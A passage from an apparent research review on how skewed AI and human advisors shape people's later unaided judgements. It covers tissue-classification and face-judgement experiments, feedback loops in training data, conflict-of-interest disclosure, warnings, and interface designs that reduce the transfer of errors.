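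Exposure to a skewed advisor can change later judgements in two ways. While people are still using the advisor, their first answers can drift towards its errors before they see its recommendation for the case in front of them. This drift adds to the effect of the advice itself. It can also remain after people stop using the advisor, so withdrawing a faulty system may not fully undo its effects.

### Errors that outlast the advice

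Vicente and Matute tested what happens after the AI's advice is removed, using their tissue-sample task, in which a supposed AI system labelled every type of sample correctly except one. Their first experiment, which did not test removal, had a transfer rate of 0.16. That figure is based on the error rates in the paper's text for the samples the AI always got wrong, which were 22% with labels and 7% without. A table in the same paper lists 19% and 6%, which would make the transfer rate 0.14.

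In the second experiment, participants classified 60 samples and then another 25 without any labels. Five of the 25 were of the type that the AI had always mislabelled. People who had seen the AI's labels got 18% of these samples wrong, while people who had never seen the labels got 5% wrong. The AI would have been wrong about all five, so the transfer rate after the labels were removed is (0.18 − 0.05) ÷ (1 − 0.05), or 0.14, down from 0.31 while they were visible.

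The third experiment had two phases of 40 samples each. The 98 people who started with labels misclassified 37% of the targeted samples, then 33% once the labels were gone. The other 99 started without labels and misclassified 7%. With that 7% as the baseline, the transfer rate was 0.32 with labels and 0.28 after they were removed.

Errors probably fell a little when the labels disappeared. Vicente and Matute report that the drop was not significant (p = 0.085), but they corrected that figure for a large number of comparisons. Without the correction, the drop from the last five targeted samples with labels to the first five without would be clearly significant.

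Forty samples of unaided practice did not protect the people who got the labels second, although the researchers had also expected that it would. This group's error rate rose from 7% to 37%, the same rate as among people who had labels from the start.

The effect appeared again in a later study of warnings, *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026). Unwarned participants misclassified 35% of the targeted samples while they had labels and 24% after the labels were removed, compared with 4% and 6% in the same two phases for people who never had labels.

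| Experiment | Transfer rate with labels | Transfer rate after removal |
|---|---|---|
| 2023, second | 0.31 | 0.14 |
| 2023, third | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 2026, third | 0.32 | 0.19 |

While people could see the labels, they absorbed almost the same share of the skew each time, but afterwards they kept anywhere from under half to nearly nine tenths of it.

### Spread to other samples

The phases without labels also included five samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells. The AI had never labelled such samples, and the rule participants had learned did not cover them. People who had used the AI tended to classify these samples in the direction of its error.

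The table shows how often people called a sample positive when they saw no label. It describes the version of the task in which samples with mostly dark cells were positive and the AI wrongly called the samples with 40% dark cells positive. Half the participants had the colours reversed.

| Dark cells | Second experiment, never had labels | Second experiment, had labels before | Third experiment, labels not yet seen | Third experiment, had labels before |
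|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0% | 2% | 0% | 5% |
| 40% | 5% | 18% | 7% | 33% |
| 50% | 43% | 58% | 53% | 74% |

In both experiments the gap on the evenly mixed samples was 15 points or more. In the third, participants even made some errors on samples with 30% dark cells, which the AI had always labelled correctly. An audit that examined only the kind of case a system gets wrong would therefore underestimate the system's influence.

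Many participants knew that the AI made mistakes. When asked afterwards, 58% of those who had used it in the second experiment said they had detected errors, as did 80.7% of participants in the third. But they were not asked whether they knew which samples it got wrong.

### First answers that drift towards the machine

Glickman and Sharot studied carryover while people were still using the advisor. In their faces task, each set of twelve faces appeared for half a second, and exactly half of the sets were more sad than happy. Fifty people first judged 150 sets alone and answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. They then judged 300 more, and after each first answer they saw an AI's answer, which was "more sad" about 65% of the time.

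Their first answers became more like the AI's, although they gave each one before seeing its answer for that set. Across the 300 sets they said "more sad" 56.3% of the time, a transfer rate of (56.3 − 49.9) ÷ (65.33 − 49.9), or 0.41. The share rose gradually from 50.7% in the first block of 50 sets to 61.4% in the last, where the transfer rate was 0.75.

The drift was much smaller in the moving-dots task. After 30 trials with an algorithm whose estimates were about 25 points too high, people's own estimates rose by about 2 points. In a longer version, 50 people worked with only the skewed algorithm for five blocks of trials. Their estimates were about 5 points too high on average, a transfer rate of roughly 0.20, and the error grew by about a point with each block.

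Longer exposure therefore produced more carryover in both tasks. The faces task may have produced more carryover overall because it was hard. People labelling the same kind of sets without help were right only 63% of the time, so for many sets a slight change in how sad the faces seemed could reverse the answer.

A drift in first answers also affects how to read the weight of advice. Suppose an advisor always runs 10 points too high, and experience with it has already raised a user's first estimates by 2. If the user then moves 0.4 of the way to the advice, the final estimate rises by another 0.4 × 8 = 3.2 points, for a total of 5.2. The measured weight is still 0.4, but the transfer rate is 0.52. In general, if k is the share of the skew already in the first estimate and w is the weight of advice,

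transfer rate = k + w × (1 − k)

The first estimate in a judge-advisor experiment is an unbiased starting point only if the judge has learned nothing from earlier advice.

### How a 3-point skew became a 15-point one

The AI in the faces task got its skew from people. Glickman and Sharot trained an image-recognition network on 5,000 judgements from 50 earlier participants, who had called 53% of the sets "more sad". The network called 65% of new sets "more sad", so the skew from an even split grew from 3 percentage points to 15.

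Noise in the training data explains the increase. Suppose some sets are so mixed that a model can't predict their labels from the pictures, and people called 53% of them "more sad". The model will match the most labels by answering "more sad" every time, which turns people's slight preference into a fixed rule. The researchers tested this by training the network on other labels with the same 3-point skew. The network's skew stayed at 3 points when the labels were otherwise correct, but it called every set "more sad" when they were otherwise random.

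People's judgements can become training data for later models, as when a hospital trains software on past diagnoses. Whether a skew grows over a full turn of this loop depends on the factor by which the model enlarges it and the transfer rate from the model to people. In the faces task, the model enlarged the skew about fivefold and people adopted 0.41 of the enlarged skew, so the skew in people's judgements roughly doubled, from 3.1 to 6.4 points. With the otherwise correct labels, the model's factor would have been 1. At the same transfer rate, the next group of people would have had a skew of about 1.2 points, and further turns would have shrunk it towards zero.

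Glickman and Sharot ran the loop only once. They did not train a second model on the answers of people the first had influenced, so the experiment does not show that such skews keep growing. The two numbers could also change from one round to the next.

### The AI's answers and the AI label

The faces task included a comparison with human advisors. New participants saw answers from people who had studied earlier participants' answers, and the new participants' first answers hardly changed. But those human advisors called only 54.8% of the sets "more sad", so the new participants had less skew to pick up.

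Glickman and Sharot then swapped the labels, telling some people that the AI's answers came from a person and others that people's answers came from an AI. Fifty people took part in each version. The transfer rates in the last column are approximate. Those for the two swapped versions are based on the assumption that people working alone would have said "more sad" half the time.

| Real source | Source participants believed in | Changed their answer when it disagreed | Rise in "more sad" first answers | Transfer rate |
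|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 32.7% | 6.4 points | 0.41 |
| AI | Person | 16.8% | 3.9 points | 0.25 |
| People | AI | 31.8% | 2.5 points | 0.5 |
| People | Person | 11.3% | 0.9 points | 0.2 |

The AI's answers caused the larger drift whether people were told they came from an AI or from humans. Glickman and Sharot suggest that an AI's skew is easier to learn because its answers are less noisy than people's. A simpler explanation, supported by the transfer rates, is that the AI's answers were about three times as skewed as the human advisors'. When people believed the source was an AI, they adopted at least as large a share of the skew from the human advisors' answers as from the AI's.

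However, the rates for human advisors are very imprecise. The confidence interval for human answers labelled as AI runs from about 0.2 to 1. The evidence on the label's effect is also mixed. The label clearly affected how often people deferred to a source that disagreed with them, as in research on algorithm appreciation. Its effect on first answers grew over the session, but the average effect across all blocks was not statistically significant.

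### What users notice about their own drift

After the dots task, the 120 participants rated how much each of the three algorithms had influenced them. They rated the accurate one highest, by about 1.1 points on a seven-point scale, and the skewed and noisy ones about the same, even though only the skewed algorithm had reliably pushed their estimates in one direction.

Glickman and Sharot also say that the skewed algorithm changed people's bias as much as the accurate one changed their accuracy. This is harder to establish, because the two changes are on different scales. One of their methods divides the change in bias by people's initial bias, which was so close to zero that the results are unstable.

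Participants could not have detected the drift from the size of their errors either, because they missed by an average of 15.0 points when working alone and 14.7 with the skewed algorithm. Their errors had become more one-sided, which only someone who recorded the direction of each miss would have seen.

### Exposure without any advice

People can also pick up a skew from a system that isn't advising them. Glickman and Sharot asked Stable Diffusion, which generates images from written descriptions, for photographs of financial managers. White men made up 85% of the results, whereas men of any race make up 44.3% of financial managers in the United States.

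In the experiment, 100 participants repeatedly saw six faces, a man and a woman from each of three racial groups, and chose who was most likely to be a financial manager. Half of them then looked at the generated images, three at a time for 1.5 seconds, over 100 trials. The other half saw abstract patterns. Afterwards everyone repeated the first task.

Participants who saw the generated images chose White men 38.2% of the time afterwards, up from 32.4% before. In the other group, the share fell from 28.4% to 27.3%. If the images count as a recommendation to choose White men 85% of the time, the transfer rate is (38.2 − 32.4) ÷ (85 − 32.4), or 0.11.

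That rate is low, but the images included no advice about any of the faces that participants judged. The experiment may still overstate the effect of seeing such pictures in everyday life. Participants looked at a hundred sets of pictures of financial managers and immediately answered a question about financial managers, so some may have guessed what the researchers were testing. The correct answer is also unclear, and a person who learned from an accurate set of photographs that most people in a job are men would shift in the same way.

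### Learned rules, wandering attention and sensible learning

Vicente and Matute offer two explanations for the errors people kept making after the labels disappeared. People may have stopped looking closely at the samples and needed time to start again, which would be a delayed effect of automation bias. Or they may have learned a new rule from the labels, such as that a sample with slightly more light cells still counts as positive.

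The errors suggest that people had learned a rule from the AI, because wandering attention should cause mistakes of every kind and these mostly went in one direction. In the second experiment, former users of the AI misclassified only 2% of the samples with 60% dark cells, compared with 3% among people who had never had labels. They also leaned towards the AI's error on the evenly mixed samples, where closer inspection would not have revealed an answer. Slow recovery of attention may still explain part of the effect, since errors on the targeted samples fell once people stopped receiving labels.

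The labels seem to have changed how much evidence people required before saying "yes", which signal detection theory separates from how well they can tell two things apart. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, found a similar change among 290 people when they compared an interface that gives recommendations with one designed around hypotheses. Performance was the same with both, but people who received recommendations required less evidence and made a different mix of errors. Experts were as susceptible as novices.

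A third explanation is that people were learning sensibly from what seemed to be a better judge. Someone who finds that an AI's answers are consistently higher than their own, and who never sees the correct answers, can't tell which of them is skewed. Let u be the typical size of the skew the person thinks their own answers might have, and a the typical size they expect of the AI's. If both skews are normally distributed around zero, the person should eventually close this share of the gap:

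u² ÷ (u² + a²)

A person who thinks their own judgement and the AI's are equally likely to be skewed should move halfway towards the AI's. The shift of about 0.20 in the longer dots experiment makes sense for someone who expects the AI's skew to be twice as large as their own. The shift of 0.75 in the last block of the faces task makes sense for someone who expects their own skew to be about 1.7 times as large as the AI's. Neither belief is absurd for someone new to the task, and Glickman and Sharot say that such updating can be viewed as "perfectly rational".

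This account fits the tissue task less well. Participants in that task knew the correct rule, had passed a practice test and made few errors without labels. They might still have doubted their own judgement when 40% of the cells were dark, but they had much less reason to defer than someone guessing the mood of twelve faces.

### The same learning from good advice

If people learn from advisors, accurate ones should improve their independent judgement. In the dots task, working with the accurate algorithm reduced people's average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points, again measured on estimates they gave before seeing its answer. The error fell by 3.6 points in a longer version of the task, and wandering attention cannot explain either improvement.

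Schultze, Stern and Schulz-Hardt found the same effect with human advisors in *Learning Processes in the Judge–Advisor System* (2025). In their first experiment, 189 students estimated distances between European capitals. They estimated ten distances without help. For another 20, some of the students received advice from earlier participants after each first estimate. The table shows the average error of the students' first estimates, as a percentage of the true distance.

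| Advice | First ten distances | Later distances |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 70% |
| From one advisor | 60% | 49% |
| From a different advisor each time | 66% | 46% |

Most of the benefit of good advice came from learning. On the later distances, the final estimates of students with advice were 28 percentage points more accurate than those of students without it. Of those points, 23 were already present in the first estimates, and only 5 came from moving towards the advice on the case at hand. Learning also accounted for at least three quarters of the benefit in two further experiments, one of which used the weights of household objects.

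Schultze and colleagues suggest that this could explain part of egocentric discounting. A judge who has already adjusted to an advisor's general level may see little reason to adjust again for each new case. If so, an advisor can have a large influence even when the weight of advice is low.

The size of the benefit depended heavily on people whose early guesses were very inaccurate. In the first experiment, 64% of students with advice became more accurate, compared with 55% of those without it. Average accuracy improved by much more than this difference suggests because students with the largest errors gained the most from seeing more plausible numbers.

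People mainly learned a sense of scale. Schultze and colleagues distinguish knowing roughly how large the answers should be from knowing which of two distances is longer, and advice improved the first much more than the second. A student whose guesses are all too low learns to raise them. By the same process, an advisor whose estimates are always too high could teach a student whose guesses are about right to guess too high.

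Yet poor advice did no detectable harm in these experiments. In the second experiment, some students saw estimates by the least accurate of 61 earlier participants, whose average error was 523%. These students' first estimates were off by an average of 235%, compared with 199% for students without advice, a difference that could be due to chance. In the third, students who saw the estimates of the worst of 76 earlier participants did not become significantly less accurate, even when nobody told them how badly that person had ranked.

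The most likely reason that skewed algorithms did harm when these advisors did not is that the algorithms were believable. People can tell that a figure several times too large is wrong, even if they don't know the right one, and can refuse to learn from it. They have no such clue when an AI is correct about five sixths of the samples, or runs 25 points high on a task where they are unsure anyway. Schultze and colleagues acknowledge that poor but plausible advice might reduce accuracy, particularly on difficult tasks. If so, people would learn more errors from a generally good system with a moderate skew than from a bad one with an extreme skew.

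### How long it lasts

Most of these experiments tested people during exposure or minutes afterwards. In the 2026 experiments by Vicente and Matute that recruited people online, the entire session took 13 to 14 minutes on average. Glickman and Sharot say that more research is needed on how long the drift lasts.

Their dots experiment gives weak evidence that the effect can fade quickly. In two of the three orders, participants used the noisy algorithm immediately after the skewed one. Yet their estimates with the noisy algorithm were not reliably different from their starting estimates. Participants knew that each algorithm was new, and the noisy one was right on average. Either fact could have helped them recover, and someone who simply stops using a skewed advisor would get no such help.

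Schultze and colleagues also did not test whether the learning lasts, but they expect it to. They argue that people have no reason to change a calibration they believe in until they receive new information, and they cite research in which people who had worked in a group remained more accurate after the group broke up. The same argument applies to a bad calibration that people believe in.

The longest delay between using an advisor and being tested without it comes from research on creativity. *When ChatGPT is gone* (2024) reports a test in which people came up with ideas on their own 30 days after using ChatGPT. They were no longer more creative than the control group, but their ideas were still more alike. *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* (2024) also warns that help from language models may hinder people's later work without them. Similar ideas are not errors, so neither paper measures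 whether an advisor's skew carries over. But the 30-day result suggests that a shared advisor can have a lasting influence on what a group produces.

### Carryover in a hospital, and in the baseline

SickKids' *Exposure to AI models may improve clinical efficiency and care* describes a nurse practitioner at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto who interprets kidney ultrasounds of children with a urinary blockage. She also oversaw an AI model that predicts how severe these cases are. The model was in a silent trial, so researchers recorded its predictions but clinicians did not use them to decide on care. She still learned to anticipate its predictions. Over three years, the share of these children whom she sent for invasive scans fell from 80% to 58%.

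The researchers attribute the change to her exposure to the model and call it "induced belief revision". They consider it beneficial in this case but warn that the same process could make care worse. The evidence comes from one clinician with no comparison group, and three years of practice might have improved her judgement anyway.

If the team is right, the case also shows a problem with measuring an advisor's influence. A silent trial is meant to measure how clinicians perform without the model, but the model had apparently already changed their performance. The transfer rate has the same weakness, because it depends on how people decide without the advisor.

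The third experiment by Vicente and Matute shows how large the resulting error can be. A hospital that tested its AI by switching it off and comparing the same people's decisions before and after would have found error rates of 37% and 33%, and calculated a transfer rate of (0.37 − 0.33) ÷ (1 − 0.33), or 0.06. The comparison with people who had not yet used the AI gives 0.32. To measure how far a system has skewed its staff's decisions, an institution therefore needs records from before the staff first saw the system's output, or a group of colleagues who never saw it.

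## Whether warnings and disclosure reduce the transfer

An institution that can't fix or withdraw a skewed advisor can still tell people about the problem. It can do this in several ways, each of which requires something different of the user.

| Message | Example | What a user needs in order to act on it |
|---|---|---|
| AI can err | "AI systems make mistakes" | A way to tell which answers are wrong |
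| This tool errs at a stated rate | "20% of its recommendations are wrong" | Their own error rate on the same cases |
| This tool is skewed in one direction | "Its estimates run high" | The size of the skew and the cases it affects |
| The advisor has an interest or a set of values | "I earn more if you buy" | An idea of how far this has changed the advice |
| An AI wrote this text | "AI-generated" | Knowledge of how AI advice differs from other advice |

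Only the message about direction describes how the advice is skewed. Users who get the other messages have to find the errors case by case or give all the advice less weight.

### Stating an error rate

Vicente and Matute tested warnings in 2026 with their tissue-sample task, in which a supposed AI system mislabels every sample of one type and no others. In the first experiment, 175 students classified 60 samples with the AI's labels and then 25 without them. Before starting, some students read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, some read that 80% were correct, and the rest read nothing about its accuracy. The AI's actual error rate was 16.7%.

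| What participants read | Errors on targeted samples, with labels | Errors after removal | Their estimate of the AI's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% | 27% |
| "80% correct" | 20% | 13% | 35% |
| Nothing | 29% | 19% | 22% |

The "20% wrong" group made significantly fewer errors than the uninformed group only in the second half of the phase with labels, by which time the uninformed group was following the AI more often. The groups did not differ significantly after the labels disappeared, or on samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which they classified in the direction of the AI's error 45% to 54% of the time.

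Vicente and Matute conclude that it is better to emphasise an AI's errors than its accuracy. Their data don't establish this, because the two informed groups did not differ significantly from each other (p = 0.997 in the second half). They also cite experiments by Kim and Song in which both wordings made people less willing to accept an AI's recommendations, with no difference between the two. However, an older study by Lacson and colleagues found that the wording mattered.

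The uninformed students estimated the AI's error rate most accurately, yet they followed its skew the most. Overrating the AI therefore can't fully explain why they followed it. They knew roughly how often it was wrong, but they couldn't tell from that which samples it got wrong.

Even an accurate error rate is useful only in comparison with the user's own. Suppose a question has two possible answers, the machine is wrong with probability m, the user is wrong with probability u, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right, so the user should keep their own answer if

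m × (1 − u) > u × (1 − m)

This simplifies to m > u. People working without AI misclassify about 6% of the targeted tissue samples, so anyone who reads that the AI is wrong 20% of the time has good reason to overrule it when they disagree, and will be right in about 80% of those disagreements. Someone who errs more often than the machine should defer to it, but this can leave a skew uncorrected, as in the earlier example of ambiguous cases.

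### Warning that AI can be wrong

The next two experiments tested a more general warning, that AI systems "are not infallible, they can also be biased and make erroneous recommendations". The second had 198 participants and the third had 243, including a group that never saw the AI's labels. That group is the baseline for both experiments in the transfer rates below.

| Group | Errors with labels | Errors after removal | Transfer rate with labels | Transfer rate after removal |
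|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second experiment, warned | 17% | 13.5% | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Second experiment, not warned | 29.5% | 27.5% | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| Third experiment, warned | 32% | 15% | 0.29 | 0.10 |
| Third experiment, not warned | 35% | 24% | 0.32 | 0.19 |
| Third experiment, no AI | 4% | 6% | – | – |

The warning significantly reduced errors in the second experiment. In the third, it made no significant difference while people could see the labels, and warned participants made eight times as many errors as people working without AI. Whether the AI over-diagnosed or under-diagnosed the disease made no significant difference in either experiment.

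Vicente and Matute argue that, in the third experiment, the warning still protected people after the labels disappeared. Warned participants no longer differed significantly from those who had never had AI help, while unwarned participants still did. This evidence is indirect, because the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other.

The two experiments used the same warning, and the difference between their results could be due to chance, so it makes sense to combine them. In a precision-weighted average calculated from the published averages and standard deviations, the warning reduced errors by about 9 percentage points while people could see the AI's labels (95% confidence interval 1 to 16), or about a third of the errors the AI had added. After the labels were removed, it reduced errors by about 12 points (5 to 18), or a little over half of the added errors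 that remained.

The warnings did not seem to reduce accuracy. In the first experiment, informed students did about as well as the others on samples that the AI labelled correctly. But people can do this task almost perfectly without help, so they lose little by ignoring good advice. Unjustified suspicion could do more harm on tasks where people need the advice. Vicente and Matute cite an experiment by Gaba and colleagues in which people trusted a fair model less when it came with an explicit warning about bias.

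### General warnings and AI labels elsewhere

General warnings have a worse record in other research. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) review experiments on how people respond to false statements by AI systems. They conclude that general warnings, which are among the easiest measures for an organisation to adopt, have the weakest and most mixed effects. In one trial, by Kıyak and colleagues, medical students using ChatGPT for diagnosis took its advice about as much whether or not they had seen the standard notice that it can make mistakes.

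Telling people where an AI system tends to fail seems to work better than a general warning, because it helps them decide which answers to check. Blanchard and colleagues cite research by Cabrera and colleagues in which people who read such descriptions caught more of the system's errors in three kinds of task.

Labeling a text as AI-written gives readers even less information than a general warning. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires some disclosures of this kind, such as telling people when they are dealing with an AI. The closest evidence in Blanchard and colleagues' review comes from Spearing and colleagues, who warned people about AI as a source of information before showing them AI-generated misinformation. The warning lowered people's general trust in AI but did not significantly reduce the influence of the false claims.

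Labelling advice as coming from AI can also make people more likely to adopt its systematic errors. In experiments by Logg and colleagues, lay people gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm. Whether a label makes someone more or less cautious therefore depends on what they already think of AI. Blanchard and colleagues point out that an organisation that warns users about its AI may also advertise it as reliable, which could cancel the effect of the warning.

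### Disclosing an advisor's interest

Regulators have long relied on disclosure to deal with biased human advisors, such as a broker who earns commission on the funds she recommends. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) showed that disclosure can backfire. Cain's dissertation of the same title reports the full results and those of a follow-up experiment, which also appears in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011).

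In the first experiment, 147 students acted as advisors or estimators. The estimators saw jars of coins for about ten seconds each and earned more for accurate guesses. The advisors examined the jars closely and suggested a value. Some advisors earned more when the estimator was accurate, and others when the estimator guessed too high. In half of the cases where advisors were rewarded for high guesses, the estimators were told so in large bold type below the advice.

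The follow-up used house prices, had 261 participants, and paired each advisor with the same estimator for four rounds. The table compares advisors who profited from high estimates with those who profited from accurate ones.

| Task and advisor's interest | Increase in advice | Increase in estimates | Transfer rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coins, hidden | $3.68 | $2.60 | 0.71 |
| Coins, disclosed | $7.68 | $3.93 | 0.51 |
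| Houses, hidden | $31,800 | $18,700 | 0.59 |
| Houses, disclosed | $50,800 | $25,800 | 0.51 |

With disclosure, estimators adopted a smaller share of the skew, but the advisors exaggerated so much more that estimates did not fall. They were slightly higher, though in both experiments the difference could be due to chance. Estimators also earned less; in the house-price task, their average payment per round fell from $1.37 to $0.87.

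Cain and colleagues suggest two reasons for the extra exaggeration. Advisors may inflate their advice because they expect listeners to discount it. They may also feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned.

Listeners who know about a conflict of interest still have to guess how much it changed the advice. The coin experiment also shows that correcting for it can move an estimate further from the truth. Estimators tended to undervalue the jars, and their average estimate was closest to the true average ($18.14 against $18.16) when the advisor's interest was disclosed and the advice was most inflated. But individual estimates were less accurate in that condition, missing by an average of $6.69, compared with $5.14 when the interest was hidden.

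These experiments may understate how much disclosure helps when the advisor is a machine. A program with fixed output won't exaggerate more because of a notice, although its developer might feel less pressure to fix it. If the coin advisors had kept their skew at $3.68 and listeners had still adopted 0.51 of it, estimates would have risen by $1.88 instead of $2.60. However, the transfer rate may have fallen because the advice was more extreme rather than because of the disclosure, since people usually move a smaller fraction of the way towards more distant advice.

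### Replications and objections

In 2019 Sunita Sah repeated the house-price experiment from Cain and colleagues' 2011 paper. Advisors again gave more skewed advice when they disclosed their interest. Like Cain and colleagues, Sah found little or no evidence that disclosure changed listeners' estimates or made them discount the advice more. When Sah combined the two experiments, listeners were financially worse off with disclosure.

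In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, Cain and Banker (2020) reply to three studies by other researchers who found that disclosure can help. Koch and Schmidt found that disclosure reduced skew when listeners received feedback and advisors could build a reputation. Church and Kuang found that it helped when listeners could punish bad advice, and Sah found that it helped where professional norms required advisors to put clients first.

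Cain and Banker object that these experiments made it unrealistically easy to recognise a lie. Koch and Schmidt's advisors knew the true value to within a narrow range, so feedback often showed that they must have lied. A patient rarely gets such evidence about a doctor, who may sincerely believe in a treatment that is also profitable. Cain is defending his own earlier work, but the objection suggests that disclosure could work when listeners have some way to tell that the advice is wrong.

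Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, also used coin jars and gave advisors reputations to protect. They conclude that mandatory disclosure can make matters worse, and may be unnecessary when advisors compete for clients.

### When disclosure makes people comply

Disclosure can also increase the transfer of a skew even when the advice stays the same. *The paradox of disclosure* (Sah, 2023) describes an experiment in which people chose between two lotteries, one worth more than twice as much as the other. In pilot studies, over 95% of people preferred the better one. When an advisor recommended the worse one without disclosing a conflict of interest, 52% chose it. When the advisor disclosed the conflict, 81% did, although they trusted the advice less. If 5% would have chosen the worse lottery without advice, the transfer rate rose from 0.49 to 0.80.

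People felt awkward about depriving the advisor of a reward. In related experiments, they worried that refusing would look like an accusation of bias. The pressure to comply was weaker when the advisor wasn't involved in the disclosure or the decision. Compliance was 84% when the advisor disclosed the interest personally and 52% when the information came from someone else. In another experiment, compliance fell from 88% to 50% when people could change their minds after the advisor left.

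This pressure is probably weaker with software, since the user has nobody to offend unless a salesperson or manager is present.

Sah describes a second effect, in which disclosing a bias makes advice more persuasive, that could apply more directly to machines. In a randomised experiment, about 450 men watched a video of a surgeon discussing treatments for prostate cancer. When he admitted that surgeons are biased towards surgery, 74% chose surgery, compared with 65% when he did not. The admission reminded them that he was an expert in surgery. A notice that a system has learned mainly from one hospital's specialists might similarly sound like a recommendation, even if it is meant as a caution.

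### A writing assistant with stated values

*Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people use an assistant less when they know what values it supposedly holds. The 149 participants, from India and the United States, wrote two short texts on subjects such as a favourite food or holiday. Some first saw a bar chart of the AI's values, others saw the AI's values next to their own, and the rest saw no values. The researchers had obtained the AI's values by asking GPT-4o 15 questions from an international survey about topics such as trust and religion.

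Among participants who saw the AI's values, the share of the final essay that came from the AI fell by an average of 20%. Gao and colleagues had expected the chart that compared the AI's values with participants' own to work best, but only the chart without the comparison led to more distinctive writing.

The chart probably made people somewhat warier of the assistant in general, or reminded them to write in their own way. It probably didn't help them spot suggestions that reflected those values, because most of the suggestions were neutral on those values. If the 20% is a relative reduction and any skew is spread evenly through the suggestions, these writers would have taken in about a fifth less of the skew, but they would also have given up about a fifth of the useful suggestions.

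### Whether it matters that users can check

If warnings work by prompting people to check the advice, they should help most where checking can reveal an error, but the evidence only partly supports this.

| Task | Could users check the answer? | Effect of the message |
|---|---|---|
| Tissue samples, second experiment | Yes | Errors fell from 29.5% to 17% |
| Tissue samples, third experiment | Yes | No clear effect with labels |
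| Choosing job applicants | Partly, by reading more pages | More checking, no clear improvement in choices |
| Diagnosis by medical students | Only if they knew enough | No detectable effect |
| Judging age from a face | No | Almost no effect |
| Writing opinions with autocomplete | No agreed answer | No significant effect |
| Political conversations with a chatbot | No agreed answer | Change in opinion fell by 48% |

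The political conversations are the clearest exception. Orchinik and Rand's warning worked even though the questions had no agreed answer, perhaps because people can resist an argument without proving it wrong. Telling people which side the chatbot was on added no detectable protection, which suggests that the warning made them more sceptical of everything the chatbot said.

A warning may therefore reduce the transfer by helping people reject bad advice and keep good advice, if they can check the advice. Otherwise, the warning can only make them trust all of it less. The third tissue experiment shows that being able to check isn't enough, because people may read a warning and then go back to following the labels.

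The evenly mixed tissue samples allow a test of this explanation within a single experiment, because nobody could find a right answer by looking more closely. In the second experiment, warned participants classified 59% of these samples in the direction of the AI's error, compared with 66% for unwarned participants. The difference was not significant, as the explanation predicts. But each person saw only five such samples, so the experiment could have missed an effect similar to the warning's effect on the other samples. Comparing different kinds of content in the same experiment would be a better test, but Blanchard and colleagues note that none of the studies they reviewed did this.

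### Stating the direction and size of a skew

A message that gives both the direction and size of a skew would let people correct for it without checking each case. None of the experiments described here tested such a message in a form people could apply directly.

In an experiment on judging ages, Kovach and colleagues gave participants accuracy figures for each age group. The figures implied that the AI said "over" too often, but they hardly changed how participants responded. People may need a simpler instruction, such as "subtract 10", which is easier to give for an estimate than for a yes-or-no verdict.

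Telling people only the direction of an advisor's bias may not help much either. Cain reports an experiment in which 112 students answered questions such as the population of the United States after seeing a figure 50% too high or too low. Some read that the person who suggested the figure wanted them to answer either too high or too low. Others read only a vague warning, or that the figure was random. The suggested figures strongly influenced the answers, and the warnings had no significant effect. But the researchers varied the warnings independently of the figures, so a student could read that a suggestion was too high when it was too low.

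A calculation shows what a more precise message could achieve. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a user's estimates have a standard deviation of 20, and an advisor's have a standard deviation of 10 and run 10 points too high. Without a message, the user gives the advice a weight of 0.39.

| Response to the message | Skew taken in | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 3.9 | 13.4 |
| Halves the weight on all advice | 2.0 | 16.3 |
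| Knows the direction, guesses the size and subtracts 5 | 2.0 | 13.0 |
| Knows both and subtracts 10 | 0 | 12.8 |

Halving the weight on the advice removes as much skew as subtracting 5, but it makes the user less accurate. Subtracting the right amount removes the skew and slightly improves accuracy. A user who knew only the direction of the error might also subtract too much. Someone who subtracted 20 would end up 3.9 points too low on average, as far from the truth as with no message.

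Writing such a message requires measuring the skew against correct answers, which isn't always possible. For example, an audit may find a gap between the salaries a chatbot recommends to men and to women without showing how much either group should add or subtract. Where the correct answer is known, a provider could usually correct the skew before anyone sees the advice, so a message to users would be most useful when an outside auditor, or an employer that bought the system, knows about a skew that the provider hasn't fixed.

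## Which interface changes reduce the transfer

Besides giving a general warning, such as the one Vicente and Matute tested, a company can change the tool itself, for example by hiding a recommendation until the user has answered, explaining it, rewording it or sometimes withholding it. Many such changes make people accept less advice, but a useful design should reduce acceptance of wrong advice more than it reduces acceptance of right advice. Otherwise, users will lose the machine's help along with its errors.

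### Telling good advice from bad

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, offer a model that separates a user's ability to tell good advice from bad from a general readiness to accept advice. In the model, a user answers a question with two options, sees the AI's answer and, if the two differ, accepts or rejects it. The hit rate is the share of right advice that the user accepts in these disagreements, and the false-alarm rate is the share of wrong advice. If the user alone is right with probability U, the AI is right with probability A, and their errors are independent, then

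accuracy = U × A + U × (1 − A) × (1 − false-alarm rate) + (1 − U) × A × hit rate

The three terms cover the cases where the user and the AI are both right, where the user rejects wrong advice, and where the user gives up a wrong answer for the AI's right one. Across ten datasets, Berger and colleagues found an average hit rate of 34% and a false-alarm rate of 20%. For a user who is right 70% of the time and an AI that is right 80% of the time, the formula gives a final accuracy of 0.56 + 0.112 + 0.082, or 75.4%.

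Discrimination, the ability to tell good advice from bad, is measured as z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate). The hit rate is the share of good advice a person accepts, the false-alarm rate is the share of bad advice they accept, and z converts each share into a position on the normal curve. Reluctance to accept advice is measured as minus half the sum of the same two z values. The table shows what happens when a design changes either measure.

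| Design | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Discrimination | Reluctance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 34% | 20% | 0.43 | 0.63 | 75.4% |
| Makes users more reluctant | 20% | 10% | 0.44 | 1.06 | 73.4% |
| Improves discrimination | 34% | 10% | 0.87 | 0.85 | 76.8% |

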